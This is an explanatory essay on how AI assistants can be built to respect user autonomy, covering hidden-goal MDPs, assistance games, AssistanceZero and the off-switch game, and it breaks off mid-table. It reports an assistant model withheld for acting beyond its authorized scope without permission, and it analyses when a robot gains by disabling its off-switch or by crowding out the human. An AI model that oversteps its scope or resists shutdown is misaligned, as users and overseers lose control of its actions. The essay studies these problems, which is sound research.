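# Should an AI assistant respect its user's autonomy because it is unsure of the user's goal, or because it is penalised for overriding the user?

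## What it means for an assistant to respect autonomy, and two ways to build it in

An AI assistant books, buys, files or edits things on a user's behalf, often through many steps that she does not watch. It respects her autonomy to the extent that it leaves her in charge of the decisions that are hers. To do this, it asks before acting when her request is unclear, leaves some tasks for her to do, and stops when she tells it to. These behaviours are commonly called *deference*.

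Companies already advertise deference. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an assistant that asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions in minor matters and waits in consequential ones. But Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in the same month OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorized scope and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the November arrival of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

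Designers can make an assistant defer to its user in two ways. Under *goal uncertainty*, the assistant holds a probability distribution over what the user wants instead of one fixed objective. It asks, waits or stops without a rule requiring it to, because it calculates that this serves the user best while it is unsure of her goal. With an *explicit autonomy term*, the designer adds a term to the objective that penalises the assistant for intruding on or overriding the user, or rewards it for leaving her in control. A *hard limit* is stricter because it rules out an action however large the expected benefit.

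### Why leave a choice with the user at all

Suppose a user insists on picking her own flight. She usually knows better than a bystander what suits her, so her choice gives an assistant designed to serve her evidence of what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that a human can switch off. In its account, a cooperative machine has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and assumes that she is good at choosing in line with them. If either condition is missing, this reason for deferring weakens.

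Having the choice may also matter to her in itself. *Value of choice* (Walker, 2020) examines this question in medicine. A patient who thinks her doctor judges treatments better and has her interests at heart has good instrumental reason to hand the decision over. She may still want a say because choosing lets her shape how her life goes, though that hardly applies to a choice between two very similar antibiotics. Even then, she may value having the opportunity to choose, whether or not she takes it up. Philosophers call this value "symbolic", a label that goes back to Scanlon's lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1986).

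John Stuart Mill made a broader claim in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He grants that people should learn from the experience of others, but says it is the privilege of a mature person "to use and interpret experience in his own way". He thinks a person's own plan of life is best because it is hers, whether or not it is the best plan in itself. According to Philosophy Now's *On Individuality*, Mill held that individuality is good in itself and not only as a means to happiness, though he thought it also served the general good.

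These reasons lead to different conclusions when the assistant already knows which flight the user wants. If her choice is valuable only as information, she loses nothing when the assistant books the flight for her. If she cares about having the choice, she loses something even though the flight is the right one, and the assistant will ignore that loss unless its objective includes it.

### A travel assistant

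This example and its numbers are invented. A user has asked a travel assistant for a flight to another city, and the assistant is choosing between a morning and an evening departure. The right booking is worth 10 to her and the wrong one minus 20. Booking the flight herself is worth 6, because she gets the one she wants but spends time on it. Asking her a question reduces the value by 1, and she answers correctly, so asking and then booking is worth 9.

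| What the assistant does | Worth if she wants the morning flight | Worth if she wants the evening flight |
|---|---|---|
| Books the morning flight unasked | 10 | −20 |
| Books the evening flight unasked | −20 | 10 |
| Leaves the booking to her | 6 | 6 |
| Asks, then books what she names | 9 | 9 |

The assistant gives the likelier flight a probability *p*, between 0.5 and 1. Booking that flight without asking is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, or 30*p* − 20. At *p* = 0.8 this is 4, less than leaving the job to her and much less than asking. At *p* = 1 it is 10, and asking only wastes her time. The payoffs include nothing for having the choice itself, so a designer who thinks the user cares about that has to add it.

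### States, rewards and beliefs

Real assistants make many such decisions in a row, and the standard mathematical model of such a sequence is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has four parts. A *state* describes the world at one moment, for instance which seats are free and what the user has typed so far. An *action* is a move the decision-maker can make, and a *reward* is a number that scores what follows from it. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy that yields the most reward on average. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, recommend decision theory as a common language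 for designers of recommenders, adaptive menus and assistants, who currently describe assistance in very different terms.

An ordinary MDP takes the reward as given. An assistant that does not know the user's goal needs a *belief*, a probability distribution over the goals she might have. It revises the belief by a *Bayesian update*: it multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have done what she just did, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use this rule for an assistant that converses with its user. In slightly simplified notation it reads

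*b*′(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × π(*a* | *s*, θ)

where θ is the user's intent, *b* the old belief, *b*′ the new one, and π the assistant's model of how a user with intent θ acts in state *s*. Say the travel assistant starts at 0.5 for each flight, and the user asks when the airport cafés open. Suppose that 40 per cent of morning flyers and 10 per cent of evening flyers would ask this (two more invented numbers). The products are 0.20 and 0.05, and the probability of the morning flight rises to 0.8. The update is only as good as π. With the two percentages the wrong way round, the same question would have moved the assistant just as far towards the evening flight.

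Uncertainty makes a machine defer to its user only when the user might do or say something that improves the machine's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* restates a standard result that an agent that can never learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the reward were known to equal the average of its belief. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. A question is worth asking only if this value exceeds the burden of getting the answer, which is counted separately.

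Common training methods do little to encourage this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages clarifying questions because it trains language models to produce single replies that people rate highly.

### The user as environment and the user as player

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) formalised the problem as a *hidden-goal MDP*, in which the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not her goal. Each episode begins with a random starting state and a goal, such as the dish she means to cook or the folder she is looking for. User and assistant then take turns. The assistant's actions typically include doing nothing, so it can weigh leaving a task to the user against its other options. Rewards are defined from her point of view. The model takes her policy as given. This policy specifies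 the probability of each action she might take in each state under each goal, and it need not be optimal. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which it plans around her policy. Designers rarely have an accurate policy to start from, so Fern and colleagues estimate one by watching the user.

In an *assistance game*, the user is a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic version, and *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats it as the base case of assistance games. The user and the assistant share one reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that only the user knows at the start. At each step, both see the state, act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward, computed with the true θ. The assistant therefore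 gains by learning what the user wants, and the user gains by teaching the assistant, although the objective does not explicitly reward learning or teaching.

A hidden-goal MDP treats the user as part of the environment, with a policy fixed in advance, whereas in the game she chooses her behaviour strategically, knowing that the assistant will learn from it. We can calculate how much this can matter in an example from the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ.

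A human with θ = 0.51 slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is above one half. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. Making one of each instead would teach the robot more about her preferences, although she would give up 0.02 immediately. The robot would infer that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

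Once the robot expects her to teach, it interprets her actions differently. Two paperclips now indicate that θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55, because anyone with a lower θ does better by making one of each. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the assistant's belief update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it has just observed.

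The gain depends on coordination, because the optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on everything beforehand. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that in a related setting, where the human's actions serve only as signals, results can be arbitrarily poor if the robot decodes the signals with a different scheme from the one the human used. Many practical systems avoid this difficulty by fixing a model of the user, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do. This turns the game back into a one-player problem with a hidden intent. But Gori and colleagues warn that an assistant designed from a single-agent model cannot adapt to a user who behaves strategically, for instance by doing something only to teach it.

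### Charges and limits

To give the travel assistant an explicit autonomy term, a designer would subtract a fixed penalty from the value of any booking the user has not approved. The penalty would be the same at *p* = 0.8 and at *p* = 1. A hard limit would instead remove unapproved booking from the list of actions, whatever its payoff. A designer can also add a penalty to a model that already relies on uncertainty. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention penalising the robot for disabling its switch as a possible extension for future work.

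It is not always obvious whether a penalty is an autonomy term. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure a penalty in the shared reward that covers reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action. That penalty represents trouble the user actually bears, as does the penalty of 1 for a question in the travel example. A designer could set the same number for another reason, to keep the assistant from interrupting even when its model of the user predicts that she would not mind. The effect also depends on what is penalised, since a penalty on questions makes the assistant ask less and may lead it to act unasked more often, while a penalty on unasked action makes asking more attractive.

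One part of the comparison is which design errs less when its model is wrong. Goal uncertainty relies on a belief about the user's goals and a model of her behaviour, while an explicit term relies on a penalty of the right size in the right place. Either design can produce an assistant that oversteps or one that does too little. In an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a similar trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" in connection with GPT-6.1 Astra.

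The two designs also differ once the assistant is certain of the goal. At *p* = 1, a travel assistant with no autonomy term books at once, because booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 9. A hard limit on unapproved booking would still make it ask. If the assistant is certain that the user wants the morning flight but she actually wants the evening one, it expects booking to be worth 10 and she gets minus 20.

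## Helping, waiting and asking when the user's goal is hidden

An assistant that cannot see its user's goal can help based on a guess, wait until she reveals more, or ask her. In a hidden-goal MDP, it takes the action with the highest expected value under its current belief about the goal. Its choice depends heavily on how bad a mistake is in the model and on whether the designer has included asking as an available action.

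### The hidden-goal MDP step by step

Fern and colleagues write the model as a tuple of nine components, ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. The table shows what each one is in the invented travel example.

| Component | Meaning | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Free seats, what the user has typed |
| G | A finite set of possible goals | Morning flight, evening flight |
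| A | The user's actions | Typing, searching, booking |
| A′ | The assistant's actions, typically including doing nothing | Booking either flight, leaving it to her |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state, goal and action | Whether a booking goes through |
| R | Reward for an action in a state under a goal | 10 for the right flight, −20 for the wrong one |
| π | The user's policy | How likely a morning flyer is to ask about cafés |
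| I_S, I_G | Probabilities of the starting states and goals | 0.5 for each flight |

Fern and colleagues let T depend on the goal for generality, so that a designer can model a simple message from the user as a change in the state whose result depends on her goal. The dependence looks odd for the number of free seats, which has nothing to do with what the user wants.

The assistant starts each episode with the belief I_G and performs the Bayesian update with π whenever the user acts. Its own actions don't change the belief, because the model assumes that they cannot change the user's goal. In the travel example, the question about the airport cafés raised the probability of the morning flight to 0.8. Suppose the user then does two more things that are each four times as likely from a morning flyer, and that the clues are independent given her goal. The odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and then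 64:1, so the probability rises to about 0.94 and then 0.985. Fern and colleagues expect that people's first few actions will often reveal the goal this quickly, even if the assistant only watches.

To do this, the assistant needs an estimate of π before it has seen much of the user. Fern and colleagues first assume that she is close to rational. For each goal, they compute the value each action would have if she had no assistant, and make the probability of an action proportional to exp(*K* × value). With *K* = 1, an action whose value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, while one whose value is higher by 0.1 is only about 1.1 times as likely. Such a *noisily rational user* usually picks the better option, but errs more often when the options are close in value. The assistant then adjusts the estimate to the habits of the person it is helping.

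The last step is choosing an action. If the assistant knew that the goal was *g*, it could work out Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action *a* now and giving the best possible help towards *g* afterwards. Since it does not know the goal, it averages over its belief:

H(s, a) = Σ_g P(g) × Q_g(s, a)

It takes the action with the highest average. Doing nothing wins when every kind of help would, on average, set the user back.

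This average is a shortcut, because each Q_g is calculated as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. Suppose the travel assistant could also wait without losing any reward. The shortcut gives waiting a value of 10, as if the assistant were about to learn which flight to book. Booking now is worth 30*p* − 20, which is below 10 unless *p* is exactly 1, so the assistant would keep waiting, even for a user who had nothing more to reveal. It would also never ask her, since asking lowers the reward by 1 and seems to gain nothing over waiting. Fern and colleagues point out that the shortcut gives no value to gathering information.

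They also tried a more pessimistic estimate, called *policy rollout*, which assumes that the assistant acts once and the user does everything else herself. Waiting leaves the booking to her and is now worth 6, so the assistant books once 30*p* − 20 exceeds 6. It still never asks, because she would answer the question and then book the flight herself, which is worth only 5.

Both assistants are unsure of the goal and neither asks, though for different reasons. An assistant can see value in a question only by looking ahead to what it would do after each possible answer. Fern and colleagues did not include questions in their experiments, but they believed a small amount of look-ahead search would be enough to handle them.

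### How hard the exact problem is

Instead of using these shortcuts, an assistant could in principle compute the best plan over the whole episode. It would then have to solve a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. In a hidden-goal MDP, only the goal is hidden and it stays the same throughout an episode, so the problem might seem easier than a general POMDP.

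In the worst case, hidden-goal MDPs are no easier to solve than general POMDPs. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving a PSPACE-complete problem. The result holds even when each action has only one possible outcome. General POMDPs become NP-complete under that restriction, which researchers believe is easier, but hidden-goal MDPs stay PSPACE-complete because the user's behaviour can still be random.

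The proof turns a logical puzzle into an assistant's task. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula is true when some of its variables are marked "for all" and the others "there exists". In the task, the user's hidden goal is one clause of the formula. She sets the "for all" variables at random, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns 1 if her clause is true. It can guarantee this reward only if the whole formula is true, so a fast method for planning the assistance would also solve the puzzle quickly.

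In this construction, the assistant can learn nothing useful about the user's goal from her actions until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological compared with the ones designers are likely to meet. Usually, a user's early actions narrow down her goal. For example, someone who takes flour off the shelf has already ruled out several dishes.

Assistance games pose the same kind of problem. *AssistanceZero* cites *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) for the result that, once the designer fixes the user's policy, finding the assistant's best response is equivalent to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker. An optimal policy for such a problem already trades off what an action would teach the assistant against what it would achieve.

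### Help that the user can ignore

Because the general problem is so hard, *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies a restricted version called the *helper action MDP*. For each thing the user can do, the assistant has one matching helper action, such as opening a door before she reaches it. If the action suits her goal, she accepts it and gains a reward of 1. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway and loses nothing. The model assumes that she manages well on her own and always recognises useful help.

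Perfect planning remains PSPACE-complete if the world is random, but a simple rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that the user's behaviour has not ruled out, weights each by its starting probability, and offers the help that suits the goals with the largest total weight.

Each refusal rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with half of that probability or more, the refusal rules them all out. If the offer suited less than half, the action the user took instead also suits less than half, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action. Her action then rules out all the goals it doesn't suit. With 256 equally likely goals, she therefore refuses at most eight offers in an episode, however long it lasts. In general, the expected number of refusals is at most the *entropy* of the starting distribution,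 which measures how spread out it is.

A poor starting belief weakens this guarantee gradually. If the assistant initially gives the user's true goal a probability of 1 in 1,024, the user may have to refuse up to ten offers. But if the assistant gives that goal a probability of zero, or the designer never listed it, there is no guaranteed limit on refusals. Fern and colleagues concede that their methods need the set of goals in advance and that it is unclear how an assistant could learn that set by observation.

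Refusals are a form of *regret*, the reward lost relative to an assistant that knows the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues use a broader measure for users and assistants who interact repeatedly. Their "assistance regret" compares the total value of the interactions with what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. It therefore also counts what the pair lose when the user's behaviour is hard to interpret, whereas Fern and Tadepalli take her behaviour as given.

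In the helper-action model, the user stays in charge at every step because the designer allowed only help that she can ignore, not because the assistant is uncertain of her goal. Even an assistant that is sure of the wrong goal can do no worse than make a useless offer. The model also includes no penalty for refused offers, although having to dismiss a suggestion every few seconds would probably bother a user.

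Advice leaves the final choice with the user too. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) advises people while inferring what they want and what biases they have. The paper contrasts this with deciding for them, which requires the assistant to know the reward function. If the assistant guesses wrong about a trip, the user wastes some time reading bad advice instead of ending up with the wrong flight, as she would if the assistant had booked it for her.

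### Opening doors and fetching ingredients

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on 12 computer science graduate students in two simple computer games. They measured savings against the fewest actions a user could have needed on her own, so the figures understate the help given to people who took roundabout routes.

In the doorman game, the user walks through a grid of 49 cells to fetch something such as wood, food or gold. She has to open a door before entering each new cell, and the door closes after one step. The assistant does not know what she is fetching and tries to open the right door before she does. A version using policy rollout saved 55 per cent of the user's actions, and a version with a fixed model of the user saved 51 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78 per cent, because the user always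 opened the first door herself.

Some participants kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. Even on poor routes, the assistant cut the cost by about half. Participants said in a survey that they liked that it tolerated their detours.

The assistant could also do nothing, but it never did, even though it was uncertain of the user's goal throughout the game. Under the reward function, opening the wrong door was no worse than waiting, and opening a door might help, so waiting was never the better choice. The reward function ignored distraction, so a user who found the swinging doors distracting would have had to put up with them.

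In the kitchen game, the user follows one of eight recipes, with ingredients on two shelves that have doors. The assistant can open the shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, and it can take several actions in a row before handing the turn back. The user cannot ignore what it does. The version that averaged over goals with a fixed model of the user saved 54 per cent of her actions, and the one that added policy rollout saved 64 per cent. The researchers noticed that the first version waited until its belief strongly favoured one recipe, whereas the second intervened more readily. The travel example shows the same pattern, as waiting is worth 10 under the first estimate and 6 under the second.

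Fern and colleagues barred the kitchen assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring can't be undone. This put a hard limit on an assistant that otherwise relies on uncertainty about the user's goal. A well-specified model would already discourage careless pouring, since adding an ingredient has low value under every recipe that doesn't use it. But unlike the ban, that discouragement weakens as the assistant considers those recipes less likely.

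In simulations of the doorman game, planning more thoroughly by searching three steps ahead raised the savings modestly, from 54 to 62 per cent, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, more thorough planning made no significant difference.

A third test used a simulated user and 810 records of people opening and saving files among 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised the list if the user ignored it and navigated elsewhere. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, down from 1.37 with an existing tool that made a single prediction from a narrower set of folders. Both the revised suggestions and the wider choice of folders contributed to the reduction.

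### When a question is worth its cost

Fern and Tadepalli listed asking the user as one way to deal with a hidden goal, but noted that people and computers often lacked a common language for it. Language models have greatly reduced that obstacle. The designer still has to include asking among the assistant's possible actions, and the assistant must have a reason to choose it.

To value a question, the assistant compares the best it can do now with the best it can do once it has the answer. Write U(a, g) for the worth of action *a* under goal *g*. Without the answer, the assistant has to pick one action for all goals, and the best of these is worth

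max_a Σ_g P(g) × U(a, g)

With a truthful answer, it can pick the best action for each goal separately, which is worth

Σ_g P(g) × max_a U(a, g)

The value of information is the second amount minus the first. It is never negative, since the assistant could always ignore the answer. It is zero when the same action is best under every goal, however uncertain the assistant is. If both flights left from the same airport and the user only wanted directions to it, the assistant would gain nothing by asking which flight she meant to take.

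In the travel example, the assistant always books the right flight after an answer, which is worth 10. Without one, it gets 30*p* − 20 by booking the likelier flight or 6 by leaving the job to her, whichever is more. The answer is therefore worth 4 as long as leaving it to her is the better alternative, and 30(1 − *p*) once booking is. Asking costs 1. The assistant books without asking only if

30*p* − 20 > 9, so *p* > 29/30, or about 0.967.

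If it has no way of asking, it compares booking with leaving the job to her. It books if

30*p* − 20 > 6, so *p* > 26/30, or about 0.867.

| Probability of the likelier flight | Book unasked | Leave it to her | Ask, then book | Choice if it can ask | Choice if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Leave it to her |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Leave it to her |
| 0.90 | 7 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Book |
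| 0.95 | 8.5 | 6 | 9 | Ask | Book |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 6 | 9 | Book | Book |

When the assistant can ask and its confidence is below 0.867, it asks and then does a job that it would otherwise have left to the user. Between 0.867 and 0.967, it asks before making a booking that it would otherwise have made without checking. At 0.9, an assistant that can't ask books the wrong flight one time in ten, and it calculates that the risk is worth taking.

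The three clues from earlier fall on different sides of these thresholds. An assistant that can't ask leaves the booking to her after the first clue (0.8) and books after the second (0.94). An assistant that can ask would ask after both of those clues and stop asking only after the third (0.985).

The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If the wrong flight is worth minus *L*, the assistant books without asking when its chance of error is below 1/(10 + *L*). In the original example, that threshold is 1 in 30. It rises to 1 in 10 if the user can cancel a wrong booking for free, so that *L* is 0, and falls to 1 in 200 if *L* is 190. So an assistant that is unsure of the goal goes ahead in minor matters and checks in serious ones, much as OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, without any rule that distinguishes the two. But it has to know how bad a mistake would be for the user. If it mistakes a non-refundable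 ticket for a refundable one, it will ask too rarely, even if its belief about which flight she wants is perfectly accurate.

Raising the deduction for asking has the opposite effect. If asking lowers the payoff by 3 instead of 1, the threshold for booking unasked falls from 0.967 to 0.9. If it lowers the payoff by more than 4, the assistant never asks, because leaving the booking to her is better than asking at low confidence, and booking unasked is better at high confidence. A training penalty on questions shifts the thresholds in the same direction.

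The calculation so far assumes that she always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she misreads the question one time in ten and that the assistant takes this into account. Her answer then raises the assistant's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, where booking is worth 7. Subtracting 1 for asking leaves 6, which is no more than the assistant would get by leaving the booking to her. Her occasional misreading is therefore enough to remove the whole benefit of asking, even though the assistant starts out as uncertain as it can be.

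### Acting for several goals at once

An assistant that is too unsure to commit and unable to ask may still be able to help. Fern and Tadepalli also mention actions that help with many possible goals. For instance, the travel assistant can fill in the user's passport details before it knows which flight she wants.

An assistant that averages over the user's possible goals will favour actions that serve several of them, without needing a special rule. Filling in the form scores well on average because it helps whichever flight the user wants, while booking the morning flight scores badly if the user wants the other one. As the user reveals more, steps that serve only the likelier goal score better on average, so the assistant gradually moves from general to specific help.

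The idea suits *shared control*, in which a person steers a robot and the robot adds movements of its own. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell have the robot choose movements by how well they suit all the objects the person might be reaching for, weighted by how likely each one is, so it can help without first settling on one. If two cups stand side by side, the robot can move its hand towards both while the person decides between them.

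The planner in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to spoken or written requests. It infers the goal from both the user's words and her actions, so what she is doing can clarify an ambiguous instruction. *AssistanceZero* classes both projects as small-scale assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer.

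This method weights the importance of keeping each goal within reach by the probability the robot assigns to it. If the robot thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the user wants the left-hand cup, it will move away from that cup to save a little effort. An assistant with the wrong belief can therefore put the user's actual goal out of reach.

### Building houses with over 10^400 possible goals

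*AssistanceZero* describes the largest test of this approach among the assistance games discussed here. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that her assistant cannot see. The house stands in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point, whoever makes it.

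The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns which actions tend to bring reward. It failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. It had not learned to work out what the user was building, though its inaction could look like deference to someone who saw only its behaviour.

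To encourage the assistant to act, the researchers tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. It then built slightly more, but the best of these versions still contributed only about 7 per cent of the house. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself. A shared reward removes this incentive, since a block counts the same whoever places it, but it gives no credit for leaving work to a user who enjoys building.

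Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and can check who has won, but an assistant isn't given the plan or told what its user will do next. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block the plan has in each cell and which action the user will take. The first prediction is in effect the assistant's belief about the goal, and the search uses both to estimate the average reward of different moves.

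Training the assistants required a simulated human, so the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with a search for good moves. The resulting model acted much like real players and built at about their speed. Assistants performed worst when trained with a model that simply maximised reward, because real people do not build that efficiently.

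With the chosen simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained first to predict what people do and then to imitate an expert helper, much as language models are trained in their early stages. The second assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and saved the human about four actions.

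Sixteen people then took part in a study using the real game. After building a house once for practice, each person built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is small and covers only one task. Its ratings mainly measure how helpful people found the assistants, so they cannot show whether participants felt the house was still their own work.

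The assistant behaved much as an account based on uncertainty would predict. When a user outlined the foundation, it dug out the inside, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the plan. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, which impressed participants. It removed them because the broken block was evidence about the plan and it had updated its estimate of that plan, not because anyone had programmed it to obey corrections.

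The small penalty for errors also encouraged the assistant to act. If an assistant considers only the immediate reward, with 1 for a right block and minus 1 for a wrong one, it should place a block whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. The travel assistant waits until it is 97 per cent sure, because the penalty for a wrong booking is twice the reward for a right one and it can ask the user instead. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often such an assistant would overstep when its mistakes are serious or permanent.

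AssistanceZero could not ask about the plan because the game had no action for asking questions. The researchers suggest applying the method to language models, which can ask questions in chat. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that an assistant trained this way would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, because it would plan over several turns without knowing the goal. They did not test this.

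Asking a question is useful if the simulated user answers sensibly, which suggests that the assistant does have an incentive to ask. How many questions it learns to ask would depend on what the judge scores. If the judge looks only at whether the task is complete, a question takes little more than a turn, and the assistant may keep asking well after a real user would have preferred to do the job herself.

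## Accepting a stop: the off-switch game

An assistant that decides for itself when to ask will sometimes go ahead when it should have asked. The user then needs to be able to stop it, and the assistant must not prevent this. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent it, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the off-switch game to study one part of corrigibility, namely whether a robot that is unsure what a human wants will let her switch it off when no rule or penalty makes it do so.

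### The robot's three choices

The game concerns a single action, such as booking the morning flight, that is worth U to the human. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot tries to get as much value for her as it can. It moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it proposes the action, she decides whether the action goes ahead.

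| Robot's move | Payoff if she would stop it | Payoff if she would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The option of acting at once covers every way of bypassing her, including disabling the switch. Because switching off scores 0, U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell explains in his thesis that the robot needs the option of switching itself off because otherwise a designer could make it accept the switch simply by giving it the goal of being off.

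The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of proposing minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[value of proposing] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average under the robot's belief. If Δ is positive, the robot does best by letting her decide. If Δ is negative, it acts without her or switches itself off, whichever is worth more on average.

In the invented travel example, switching off corresponds to leaving the booking to the user, which is worth 6. Compared with that, the right booking gains 4 and the wrong one loses 26. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that she wants the morning flight. Booking it at once gains 1 on average. Proposing it gains 3.6 on average, because she approves it if it is right and refuses it if it is wrong. Δ is therefore 2.6.

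### Why proposing is never worse

The main theorem is that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. The proof compares proposing the action with each alternative in turn.

If U is positive, proposing and acting at once both yield U. If U is negative, acting at once yields a loss, while proposing yields 0. Proposing therefore never does worse, and it does better on average if the robot assigns any probability to a negative U.

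Switching off yields 0 in every case. Proposing also yields 0 when U is negative, but it yields U when U is positive. Proposing therefore does better on average if the robot assigns any probability to U being positive.

Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min( Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] )

The first amount is the average harm her veto prevents. The second is the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good. The logic is the same as for the value of information.

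The proof relies on her decision depending on U. Suppose a designer instead models the human as random noise that lets the action through with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the action is worth. Proposing is then worth *q* × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it can never be worth more than the better of switching off and acting. If E[U] is 1 and *q* is 0.8, proposing is worth 0.8 and the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an interruption to a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the action was a good idea. A hidden-goal MDP avoids this problem because the user's policy depends on her goal, so a stop is evidence about that goal.

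Uncertainty gives this robot a reason to keep the switch, whereas an earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues (2015) could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. But the theorem assumes that the robot already aims to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building an agent with that aim a difficult open problem, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown.

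### How strong the incentive is

The theorem settles the sign of Δ but not its size. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With a rational human,

Δ = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

where φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. Φ(−1/σ) is also the probability that the action is harmful, in which case she will stop it.

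| σ | Probability that she stops the action | Δ if consulting her is free | Δ if consulting her costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.396 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.004 | −0.046 |

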